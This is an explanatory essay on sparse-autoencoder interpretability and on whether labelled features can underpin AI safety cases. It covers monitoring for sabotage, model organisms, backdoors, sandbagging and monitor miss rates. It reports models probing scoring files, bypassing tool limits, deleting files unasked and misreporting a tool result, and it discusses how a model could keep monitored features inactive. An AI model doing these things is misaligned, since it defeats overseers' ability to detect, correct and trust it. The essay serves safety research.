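The condition is very demanding. With 50 active atoms, no two could have a similarity above about 0.01. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how nearly a dictionary satisfies it:

$$q^* = \sup\left\{\, q \;:\; \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1} \right\}$$

Here $\mu_q$ and $K_q$ are the similarity and the number of active atoms at quantile $q$. A dictionary scores close to 1 if the condition fails only for its most similar pairs and most crowded activations. (The similarity is measured after rescaling the space to suit the dictionary, rather than as an ordinary cosine.)

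Hu and colleagues' design, BiJumpReLU, lets a latent fire on strongly negative inputs as well as strongly positive ones. BiJumpReLU's stability was 99.8% for the smaller Gemma 2 model on Wikipedia text, compared with 98.4% for JumpReLU and 39.3% for TopK with 50 active latents.

Hu and colleagues then checked whether stability correlates with monosemanticity, which people judged by inspecting a sample of latents. The rank correlation was 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type, which suggests that dictionaries with clearly distinct directions are easier to interpret. But each of the 40 points is an average over many latents, and the same five SAE designs recur throughout, so other differences between the designs could explain part of the correlation. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that a direction can be clearly separate from all the others and still encode a distinction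 that doesn't match human categories.

Researchers compared atoms with HowNet's sememes by running HowNet entries through two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. For each sememe, they looked for the single atom that best picked out the entries annotated with it, and then for the best combination of atoms from any layers. About 1% of sememes had a near-perfect match with a single atom, while most needed a combination of more than six.

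They scored each match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of selected entries that have the sememe) and recall (the share of entries with the sememe that are selected). Suppose a sememe such as "animal" applies to 100 of 1,000 entries. The table shows four possible outcomes:

| Best match | Entries selected | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow atom | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
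| Seven narrow atoms, all within the category | 90 | 90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seven atoms that cut across the category | 180 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| No better than selecting every entry | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The published results mostly resemble a move from the first row to the second. Combining atoms raised recall considerably without lowering precision, so each selected atom seems to cover part of the sememe. An "animal" sememe might be covered by atoms for birds, fish, livestock and so on, as we would expect from feature splitting.

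With a composite match of this kind, someone looking for animals can still build a good detector from several latents, even if no latent has the label "animal". If nothing matched, no selection of latents would work, however clear their labels were. But a composite match makes interventions harder. Hu and colleagues suggest that changing a single direction may alter only part of a concept while disturbing other concepts that share that direction, which could explain why attempts to edit a model's knowledge are often incomplete or have side effects.

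The search could exaggerate how well the atoms match sememes. It chooses the combination with the highest F1, so a combination can't do worse than the best single atom. With enough narrow atoms, it could also reproduce an arbitrary list. If each entry had an atom that fired on it alone, 100 atoms would perfectly recover 100 entries chosen at random. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spread over more layers didn't score higher, which removes one worry about the search, but a comparison with random groups of entries would be more informative. They also found that sememes with more entries need more atoms, but this could happen whether the atoms capture parts of a sememe's meaning or the search is just piecing together a list of entries.

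The study also starts with human meanings and looks for atoms that match them, so it can't show how many atoms match no human meaning. Counting those atoms would require searching for the combination of human meanings that best describes each atom. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that this search should usually succeed. If it failed for an atom, that atom might represent an unfamiliar concept, or HowNet might lack the right meaning. When Hu and colleagues inspected apparent mismatches by hand, they found that some came from gaps or mistakes in HowNet's annotations.

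### Discovering concepts nobody specified

Researchers who compare latents with a list of human concepts already know what they are looking for. Peng and colleagues think that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts but are powerful tools for discovering unknown ones.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain some disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested whether classifiers could detect known concepts in 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on latents didn't outperform classifiers trained on the original activations. In another study, four simpler methods detected 500 known concepts better than an SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than SAEs at steering a model toward a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising, because a reconstruction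 has less information than the activation it came from.

People can't train a classifier to detect the concepts that matter when they don't yet know which ones do. Movva, who co-wrote the position paper, led a study of which qualities of a headline predict engagement. The method trains an SAE on headlines, selects the latents that best predict engagement, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

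An SAE's mistakes do less damage when it is used to generate hypotheses than when it is used for detection. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protest get more engagement, people or a language model can mark which headlines are about protest. The researcher can then test the hypothesis without the latent, so it doesn't matter much if the latent missed half of the protest headlines.

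Peng and colleagues also cite an analysis of how a language model adds 36 and 59. The analysis used sparse features similar to an SAE's latents, including one for sums of roughly 40 and 50 and another for answers ending in 5, which together lead to 95. Most people wouldn't add these numbers this way, but both features represent familiar concepts and have short descriptions.

Peng and colleagues usually use "unknown" to describe a concept the researcher couldn't specify beforehand. They explain in a footnote that such a concept may be familiar once found. For example, a researcher may understand surprise well without knowing that it predicts clicks. However, a latent that nobody can describe can't yield a hypothesis, even if it predicts engagement better than any other.

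But the same procedure could reveal that the labels leave something out. Suppose ten latents together predict, 80% of the time, which of two headlines will do better. If people annotate the headlines for the ten labeled concepts and those annotations predict the winner only 74% of the time, the labels have missed something useful. Researchers would then know where to look, but not whether the missing part was a foreign concept or a familiar one with a careless label.

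### Can people learn a concept they lack?

People may be able to learn concepts that are now foreign to them, and the best evidence comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, so it did not have to adopt human players' concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero. After studying positions that exemplify these concepts, four top grandmasters improved at solving such positions.

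Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can learn. This is encouraging because they taught it with chess positions rather than a verbal definition, so people may be able to learn a concept from examples even when nobody can write an adequate label for it.

Better solutions don't prove that a grandmaster has acquired AlphaZero's concept. Two people can choose the same move for different reasons, and a grandmaster might translate an example into ideas he already had. To count as a human concept in Freiesleben's sense, the pattern would also have to be something that one grandmaster could, say, teach to another who hadn't studied the positions. The four students were also world-class players, who are much more likely than most people to learn such concepts. Their success shows that some people can learn some machine concepts, but not how many concepts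 people can't learn.

Chess also makes it unusually easy to check what someone has learned, because a position has better and worse moves. An obscure latent in a language model may have no equivalent of a good move. Researchers could instead show people passages on which the latent fires and ask them to predict whether it fires on new ones. If people got much better with practice but still couldn't explain how they did it, they would have learned to recognize a concept before they had a name for it.

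Hewitt and colleagues have proposed coining new words for machine concepts. A new word would make a concept easier to discuss only if people could learn when to apply it. Every latent already has an arbitrary name, its number in the dictionary, but people cannot infer its meaning from that number. "Smartphone" is useful because people can point to examples and agree about most new cases. People would need to be able to do much the same with a word for a latent. Ideally, those who had learned the word could also predict what happens when researchers remove the latent.

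### What a model can put into words

So far, people have tried to describe the features, but a model can also put some of its own internal representations into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which ones Anthropic's Claude models can describe. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws a comparison with people, who can describe a plan about where to go shopping but are mostly unaware of how their brains adjust their posture.

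Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with words rather than looking for directions and labelling them afterwards. For each layer $\ell$, they calculate how a small change in an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ would affect the model's final layer at that position and later ones. They average this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

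Combining this average with the step that turns the final layer into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "spider" direction generally makes the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from so few directions.

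The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations but has a large effect on the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, without mentioning a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed to 6.

They also compared the J-space with everything outside it. They recorded Claude's activations when it was about to discuss a concept and split each concept's activation pattern into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside had only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. In one experiment, the model had to choose and name an item from a category such as sports. The researchers tried to change its choice by swapping in either the J-space part or the remainder of a different item's pattern, keeping every change the same size. Swapping the J-space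 part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

In a similar experiment on questions with an unstated intermediate step, the figures were 61% for the J-space part and 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when the researchers blocked its effect on the concept's representation within the J-space.

The 90% of the variance that lies outside the J-space doesn't necessarily represent things no one can put into words. About 93% of the variance in the patterns for ordinary concepts also lies outside it, and Claude can discuss those concepts by name. The share of variance outside the J-space therefore can't measure how much of the model is foreign to people.

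The remainder also contains information that people can describe easily. When Claude continues a text with fixed-length lines, it breaks them in about the right place, yet no numbers appear in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the number appears there and the model can report it. In both cases, the model represents the length in some form. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the Spanish direction with the French one while Claude was working with a Spanish passage. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

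Whether a model is ready to say something is a separate question from whether people can describe it. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of SAE features have directions aligned with the J-space. Most of the others concern low-level syntax and bookkeeping, and seem similar to the position and spelling latents that earlier studies managed to describe. These features may be tedious to label, but that doesn't make them foreign to human concepts.

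The J-lens has one direction per token, but many familiar concepts have names several tokens long. Some concepts fall outside the J-space for this reason alone. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) therefore uses promising single tokens as clues to longer phrases. For example, if the J-lens finds "black", the model being studied generates phrases that start with "black" and would fit the text. The method then constructs a direction for each phrase and checks how well it matches the activation, which can distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

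Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts that require an unstated concept whose name spans several tokens. Across five models, their method ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of prompts with the J-lens and 54.5% with a newer lens. When they added the right phrase to the list of candidates, the success rate rose to 80–99%, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was missing from the list. A weak explainer has the same problem when it fails to propose the right description of a latent.

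Both lenses can only find concepts that have names, since one starts from the vocabulary and the other from phrases that a language model proposes. What they find is therefore usually recognizable. A concept with no name would have no direction of its own in either lens, and if a model used one in its reasoning, the J-lens might show it as a scatter of loosely related words or miss it altogether. The finding that changing the recognizable parts often changes the model's conclusion is more informative than their being recognizable.

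Gurnee and colleagues suggest that words have this role because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, this would help explain why language models use familiar concepts, in addition to their having learned from human writing. A model that also generated images might then use visual representations that have no compact description.

Even in Claude, the top words at some positions make no sense to the researchers. They don't know whether these cases are noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or something real they don't recognize. They also haven't measured how often each occurs.

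## What does a safety case need from the features?

How much an unnamed feature matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the dictionary. In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith distinguishes existence proofs, such as finding one feature for deception, from exhaustive guarantees, such as ruling deception out. He thinks looking for explicit features may work perfectly well for existence proofs.

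A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Researchers have proposed building one from learned features, either by listing all the features and checking that none is dangerous, or by identifying a few dangerous ones and watching for them.

### Listing every feature

Elhage and colleagues raised the first idea in 2022, in their work on superposition. If researchers could examine every feature in a model, they could say that certain features don't exist. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) calls this enumerative safety, and describes it as an "ambitious dream". The aim is to explain the model's computations through a complete list of its features, and so guarantee that it won't do things like deceive people.

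*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why the idea is attractive. Machine learning researchers normally measure average performance over a distribution of inputs, whereas a claim like "the model will never manipulate us" covers every input, including ones unlike those tested. Nobody can test every input, but people could in principle work through a finite list of features. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

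The argument has four premises:

1. The dictionary contains every feature that the model uses.
2. People know what each of these features means.
3. Every dangerous behavior depends on a dangerous feature or a dangerous combination of features.
4. People have checked the features and their combinations, and found none that is dangerous.

If all four are true, the model won't behave dangerously on any input.

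Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to think a complete dictionary is possible. A model wouldn't have learned a sophisticated concept unless the concept helped with some training example. A dictionary trained on all of the model's training data could therefore, in principle, find every concept. But this assumes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and all existing dictionaries leave some reconstruction error.

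Knowing what every feature means might not require a separate name for each. Olah hopes that features come in families, such as "token X in language Y". With 10,000 tokens and 20 languages, that family would have 200,000 features, but anyone who understood the two variables could skip most of the labels. The premise would still fail if some features belonged to no family that people understand, or if the labels were wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes SAE features as human-interpretable but warns that without the right settings they may collapse, duplicate or absorb one another.

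Checking combinations of features is harder than checking features one at a time. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, which form about 578 trillion pairs. Pairs matter because a single feature is rarely dangerous by itself. For example, a model needs to represent deception to follow the plot of a spy novel. The original proposal allowed for this and suggested the subtler goal of showing that deception features play no part in certain circuits (groups of connected features that carry out a computation). That would require people to understand the connections as well as the features.

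### Watching for a few features

In 2024, Anthropic published a post sketching safety arguments for future models that might be capable of causing a catastrophe. One sketch relies on an SAE or a similar method. It concerns a model that may also be capable of sabotage, such as putting subtle flaws into code, hiding its abilities during tests, or manipulating the systems that oversee it. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and its author doesn't think it fully deals with the risk.

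Its main argument also has four premises:

1. Developers can identify features of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, that almost never fire in harmless use.
2. The model can't reason its way to serious sabotage without at least one of these features firing.
3. When one fires, the monitoring system ends the session, and people respond in time to prevent serious harm.
4. The model hasn't learned to keep these features inactive.

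If all four are true, the developers will catch serious attempts at sabotage.

To find the features, the imagined developers first list human concepts related to sabotage, including secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that has shown no sign of being able to sabotage anything labels every feature in the dictionary, and the developers select the features whose labels match their list. They also instruct or steer the stronger model to misbehave and record which features fire. People then examine this shortlist and separate features of moderate concern, such as deception, from those of high concern.

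Developers search the feature labels for a list of human concepts, which the SAE's training never used. The search would miss a dangerous feature if it had no adequate label, or if its label matched nothing the developers had thought of. The experiments with misbehavior can avoid this problem because they select features by activity. Even then, someone has to look at an unfamiliar feature and decide how worrying it is.

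The main support for the necessity claim, that serious sabotage can't happen without these features, comes from tests on three model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. The hoped-for result is that at least one feature of high concern fires whenever a model organism misbehaves, none fires in harmless situations, and switching the features off prevents the misbehavior. The developers can use features learned before the model's final stages of training if those stages don't change what the features mean. Otherwise they have to repeat the whole search on each model organism, without using any information about how researchers made it.

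The developers also try to limit the number of missing features. They estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a backdoor (hidden bad behavior that appears only in a specific context) and how many an SAE needs to learn a feature. Suppose a backdoor takes at least 1,000 examples and the SAE needs 100. Training the SAE on a fifth of the model's data would expose it to about 200 examples of any such backdoor, which should be enough. This reasoning assumes that accidental misalignment takes at least as many examples as a deliberate backdoor.

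As a last check, a red team builds misaligned models and tries to get them past the monitors. The team knows the procedure but not which features the procedure found. The developers also never train the model on the features' activity, so that training does not reward suppressing them.

A separate part of the sketch deals with models that behave well only when they believe they are in a test. The developers tell the model either that it is in a test or that it is in real use without monitoring, and they steer features related to truth so that it believes them. If the model performs much better when it believes it is in real use, it may have been hiding its abilities.

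All of this requires understanding only a few features, those of concern and those related to truth, so millions of others could stay unlabelled. But the necessity claim also covers those other features, everything in the reconstruction error, and anything the model does without an explicit feature for it. The post doesn't assume that SAE features are real components of the model, so it states the claim in terms of processes: reasoning of high concern must not take place through any process that fails to trigger the features of high concern.

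### Doubts about finding the features

There may be no features that fire almost exclusively on harmful plans. The post's author expects a feature for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" to fire when the model writes about the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises a similar concern about chat models, which probably have many concepts for how their actions affect users' beliefs. Most of these would be harmless or useful, and the malicious ones could be hard to distinguish.

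The sketch allows few false alarms, because the developers withdraw the model if the features of high concern fire more than a handful of times. Suppose a handful means five, and the model handles 10 million sessions a day for 100 days, or a billion in total. Those features could then fire in at most one harmless session in 200 million.

One reader of the post pointed out that this rarity also makes the features hard to find. An SAE generally learns only what occurs in its training data, and a feature of high concern should almost never fire in ordinary use. Developers would have to find it in artificial situations, such as a story about a dishonest car salesman, and hope that the same feature fires when the model lies about code it has sabotaged. The reader thought researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this is likely, but not enough to be highly confident.

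The author agreed that finding these features was an open problem and suggested combining them. An alarm might go off only when the feature for harmful intent is active and the features that attribute thoughts to a fictional character are inactive. This should reduce false alarms about Voldemort. But a model that planned real harm while writing as a character would no longer set it off.

### Does ablation show necessity?

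Another reader questioned the necessity claim. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving, the feature contributed to that misbehavior, but other combinations of features might still produce sabotage, or sabotage might not need to work through features at all. The reader also expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, since more capable models could presumably find more ways to cause harm.

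Suppose there are two ways to plan sabotage, and only one of them uses feature A. If all three model organisms happen to plan that way, switching off A stops the sabotage in all three, but the deployed model may plan the other way. Researchers found backup routes like this when they removed latents for names from GPT-2.

A third participant was more optimistic, under two conditions. The feature would have to be necessary for every instance of misbehavior in a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers would have to find it without much searching through those instances. The participant would then be more than 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model. Catching four in five attempts would cut the risk to a fifth, as long as the developers responded by shutting the model down. But the participant thought researchers were unlikely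 to find such a feature.

The condition about searching matters because many latents in a large dictionary will match by chance. Suppose an irrelevant latent has a 1% chance of seeming to match the misbehavior of any one model organism. Its chance of matching all three is one in a million, so a dictionary of 34 million latents would contain about 34 false matches. Ablation would eliminate many of them, but it would still test only those three models.

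The post raises several further problems. Whether a feature is harmful may depend on the circuit it is part of. A model's representations could change over a long session until the learned features no longer detect its reasoning. Real misalignment might work differently from the kinds researchers know how to create. If only a highly capable model can label the subtlest features, developers would have to trust that model before they could check the one they want to deploy.

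### Three suppositions about the unnamed features

Both arguments depend on what the unnamed features do, which nobody knows. The table shows how each would fare under three suppositions.

| Supposition | Listing every feature | Watching for a few |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed features are harmless detail | Succeeds only if evidence other than labels shows that they are harmless | Unnamed features pose no threat |
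| Dangerous plans still pass through named features | An incomplete list would include the danger but couldn't rule out others | The necessity claim is true |
| Dangerous plans run through unnamed features | The danger is among the entries that nobody can read | The monitor stays silent |

The idea that unnamed features are harmless detail has some support. Sun and colleagues studied dense latents that had seemed meaningless and found that many track things like position or spelling. But failing to find a label for a feature isn't itself evidence that the feature is harmless, so someone would have to show that it is harmless in another way.

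One way to make a safety case would be to remove every part of the model that people don't understand and run only the rest. A reader suggested this to Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, written in a personal capacity, Nanda asks how researchers who found no sign of deception would know they hadn't just missed it, and whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. The reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% could run that part alone, without the 0.1% that might contain the deception.

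Others accepted the logic but doubted it would work in practice. One thought no explanation so far had captured more than about 20–50% of even the small part of a model it was meant to explain. Another pointed out that an SAE's reconstruction can carry information missing from its labels, for example in the exact strength of each latent. Running the reconstruction instead of the model would therefore preserve some of what people don't understand. Many pieces that each make sense could also add up to something unexpected.

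Another possibility is that dangerous plans still pass through named features, whatever the unnamed ones do. This is nearly the same as the necessity claim, so the monitoring argument is strongest here. Research on Claude gives it some support, since changing the representations that Claude could put into words often changed its conclusions. But those experiments used ordinary questions, not plans that a model might conceal. If dangerous plans do pass through named features, a list of named features would include the dangerous ones even if it were incomplete. But the list couldn't be used to show that they do, so anyone who relied on it would also have to assume the monitoring argument's necessity claim.

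If dangerous plans run through unnamed features, the two arguments fail in different ways. A careful reviewer of the whole list would at least see that many entries had no explanation, and could refuse to approve the model. Someone watching the monitor would see no alarms, just as they would with a safe model.

This could happen even if the model uses no concept foreign to people. A plan might depend on a familiar concept that is spread over many latents or lost in the reconstruction error. The plan might also have no representation of its own. Smith points out that many animals pursue reproductive success effectively through many separate behaviors, without representing that goal anywhere. A model could similarly have many small habits, each with an accurate and innocent label, that together amount to pursuing a goal, and labelling every feature would not reveal that goal.

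Tests on model organisms may make this possibility look less likely than it is. People design these models, often by training them on written examples of bad behavior, so the models probably misbehave using human concepts. The features of concern could then flag every model organism and still miss a plan that another model developed through trial and error.

### How often would a monitor miss?

Even when a dangerous plan does involve a feature that people could name, a monitor can fail at several points. The probabilities in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones:

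| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| The dictionary has captured the feature in a latent | 0.8 |
| If so, the latent fires when the model uses the feature | 0.8 |
| If so, people have recognized its label as concerning | 0.7 |

The monitor succeeds only if all three happen:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.448$$

So it catches about 45% of attempts, although no single step looks terrible. Perfect labelling would raise the figure only to 64%.

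Repeated attempts help with only one of the steps. If the model needs many sessions to carry out its sabotage, a latent that fires 80% of the time will almost certainly fire in at least one of them. But if the dictionary has no latent for the feature, or people have misread the label, detection fails in every session. The chance of detection therefore can't rise above the combined probability of those other two steps succeeding, which is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

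A plan that involves several features gives the monitor more chances to detect it. With three features and independent failures, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.552³, or about 83%. Real failures probably wouldn't be independent, because the same SAE has to capture all three features and the same model labels them.

Developers can avoid estimating each step by testing the whole procedure on models that they know to be misaligned. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in 30 independent tests is $(1-p)^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the tests can't rule out at 95% confidence:

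$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

Thirty successes in a row therefore show that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. With only three model organisms, as in the sketch, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63%. A monitor that caught 45% of misaligned models would still catch all three about 9% of the time. Developers would need 299 successes in a row to bring the limit down to 1%.

These limits apply only to models similar to the ones tested. Thirty variations on a single recipe for misalignment would be much weaker evidence than thirty independent models. The post also raises the concern that developers who keep improving their procedure over repeated rounds with the red team could fit it to the kinds of model that the team knows how to build. If the deployed model plans using features unlike any in the tests, the calculated miss rate doesn't apply to it.

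### Arguments that need no names

A detector doesn't need a label if it makes accurate predictions. Researchers can collect activations from cases of sabotage and from harmless cases, train a linear probe to tell them apart, and test it on new cases. Anthropic's post mentions that such probes could replace SAE features in a broadly similar safety case. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective. Probes also need very little extra computation, because they use activations the model has already computed while processing the text.

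An unlabelled latent could serve the same purpose. If a latent fired before every act of sabotage in the tests and almost never otherwise, developers could use it to trigger an alarm without knowing what it represents.

People have less reason, though, to expect a detector without a name to work on new kinds of cases. In Olah's example, an image model detects a dog's snout, fur and eyes in one layer and the whole head in the next. A probe on the earlier layer can predict dog heads very accurately by combining the parts, even though that layer doesn't really represent a dog's head. A probe for sabotage might likewise learn to combine secrecy with changes to code, and then miss a model that sabotages an experiment by writing a misleading summary. Probes also require examples of the behavior in advance, so they are poorly suited to dangers nobody has thought of.

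Anomaly monitoring can detect unusual activity without examples of dangerous activity. Developers record the model's activations on a large set of trusted inputs, work out the normal range, and flag anything far outside it. They could measure that range using latents or the size of the reconstruction error, and neither would need a label. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes anomaly monitoring as a rare use of interpretability in which people don't have to understand the result.

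Most unusual activity is harmless. A question in a rare language might produce more unusual activity than an ordinary request that the model is quietly sabotaging. If the model was already scheming when developers recorded its normal activity, scheming would count as normal. An alarm that only indicates something unusual also gives investigators little help, because they would have to work out what happened from the transcript, which could look innocent.

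Names also matter because people have to understand a safety case before they can reasonably accept it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever decides to deploy a model should be able to explain and challenge the reasoning behind the decision. They allow simplifications, but someone must show that each is "true enough" for that decision. They also want decision-makers to record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

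If developers applied this to a dictionary, they would treat "this latent represents deception" as a simplification they need to defend. It could be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for concluding that a model is never deceptive. Unnamed latents would go on the list of things people don't understand, and developers would have to justify ignoring them.

### How much confidence interpretability can supply

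*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concludes that interpretability is "very far" from providing the confidence that a major part of a safety case would need. It describes enumerative safety as exciting if possible but "likely unachievable with current techniques". It also rates how much confidence each method's results deserve. Dictionary learning, probing and automated labelling are rated low, and methods that intervene on a model's components and circuits are rated medium. None of the listed methods is rated high.

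Low confidence is enough for some purposes. The same document recommends such methods for debugging, for guiding people who search for a model's weaknesses, and for low-compute monitors that pass suspicious cases to more reliable ones. It also allows that monitoring a process that precedes deception could one day support a strong safety case, after enough validation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that mechanistic interpretability could help with safety cases if it is thorough enough.

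Nanda has since become more pessimistic about complete understanding. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he writes that he doesn't expect current lines of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise". According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that his team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work it can test on today's models.

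He still considers interpretability worth funding as one of several imperfect safeguards. The invented monitor that misses 55% of attempts would be useful in that role. If a second safeguard missed 20% and the two failed independently, only 11% of attempts would get past both. But safeguards that rely on similar AI systems may fail together. Olah warned in 2023 that automating interpretability with AI could make its failures more correlated with those of other safety approaches.

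## How far do safety audits rest on named features today?

Safety cases built on learned features are still proposals, but Anthropic already uses SAEs to investigate its models before release and reports the findings in the system cards that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a section on monitoring feature activations, and the cards from 2026 describe more such work. The investigators usually start with a behavior or concept that worries them and look for a few features that match it, so they don't examine most of the SAE's features.

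Simpler tools can sometimes do the same job as SAEs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and his colleagues had teams search for an objective hidden in a language model. SAEs at first seemed the best tool for this kind of task. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning instead of their exact words, was a good alternative, and that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues had realized. Semantic search requires access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

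### Searching transcripts for listed concepts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an SAE for one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers trained it on a snapshot of the unfinished model and checked that its sparsity and reconstruction error stayed stable on other snapshots.

The researchers began with a list of concepts, including deception, distress and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it may be in a test). An automated pipeline produced pairs of contrasting texts, which they used to find a matching feature for each concept. They then monitored these features on a sample of training transcripts and had Claude pick out the notable cases.

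The pairs of texts can identify a latent by its activity, so the latent doesn't need a label beforehand, but the concept does need a name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected partners could use, describes a small extension in which researchers added features they had noticed while studying individual transcripts. This let them add a concept to the list after seeing it in a transcript, but someone still had to recognize it.

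For Mythos Preview, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation in a transcript and flagged the transcript if that activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. If the training transcripts resembled that set, each feature would flag about 1% of them even if the model did nothing wrong. Fifty independent features would together flag about 40% ($1-0.99^{50}$). Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers removed those in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. They read the most worrying groups themselves.

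In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a "security bypass" feature fired while the model found a way to run commands that its tools didn't offer. Anyone reading these transcripts could have seen the problem without the features. The features mainly helped the researchers find these transcripts among a great many others.

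A third case depends more on the feature's label. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. This was a valid solution, but a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered it. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral. If the feature responds to something milder, such as regret about a clumsy workaround, there is much less reason to worry. Anthropic illustrates the label with the examples that activate the feature most strongly and the tokens it promotes, but describes no intervention on the feature.

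The monitoring also uncovered problems with training tasks. Features for evaluation awareness gave true positives on about one in a thousand reinforcement learning transcripts from Opus 4.6. Some of these transcripts came from broken tasks, such as a request to prove a false theorem or to use a database that nobody had set up. The model usually also wrote that it suspected a test, so Anthropic could check the features against the model's text.

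Anthropic never trained Mythos Preview directly on feature activations, which could have taught the model to keep those features inactive. But Anthropic did fix some of the training problems that the features revealed. These fixes put some indirect pressure on the features, because they remove the training episodes in which the features fire and leave the others.

### A deception feature and a wrong answer

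In one test of Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem when the correct answer was 491. The model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

Anthropic computed an attribution graph and concluded that the model's false report came from an earlier calculation, not from an intention to deceive. The model had already worked out the answer while reading the question, and an "ends in 91" feature represented that result. The tool's output activated an "ends in 92" feature, which promoted the other answer but had less influence.

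However, deception features fired after the model had written 491. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, which produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the model recognized its statement as misleading only after making it. So their first guess about what caused the answer was wrong, although the deception label probably described what the model represented.

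This explanation depends on only a handful of readable features, so it would hold even if most of the dictionary were unreadable. Ruling out a second cause is harder, because an unlabelled feature or the reconstruction error could also have influenced the answer. Anthropic doesn't report removing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model then output 492.

Another attribution graph has better support from outside evidence. During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The graph traced the error to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggested that the model had memorized the wrong answer. This explanation fits the training records, which show that the developers had mistakenly rewarded the model for answering 48.

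### When steering surprises the people who wrote the labels

Anthropic ran further causal tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, which sometimes took destructive actions such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue them with and without steering. They steered with directions whose interpretations seemed relevant. Some were SAE features, and others were vectors for emotions and personality traits, obtained by contrasting the model's activations on different texts.

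Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering toward frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Anthropic found this somewhat unexpected and suggests that negative emotion vectors make the model stop and think, as negative moods can make people ruminate.

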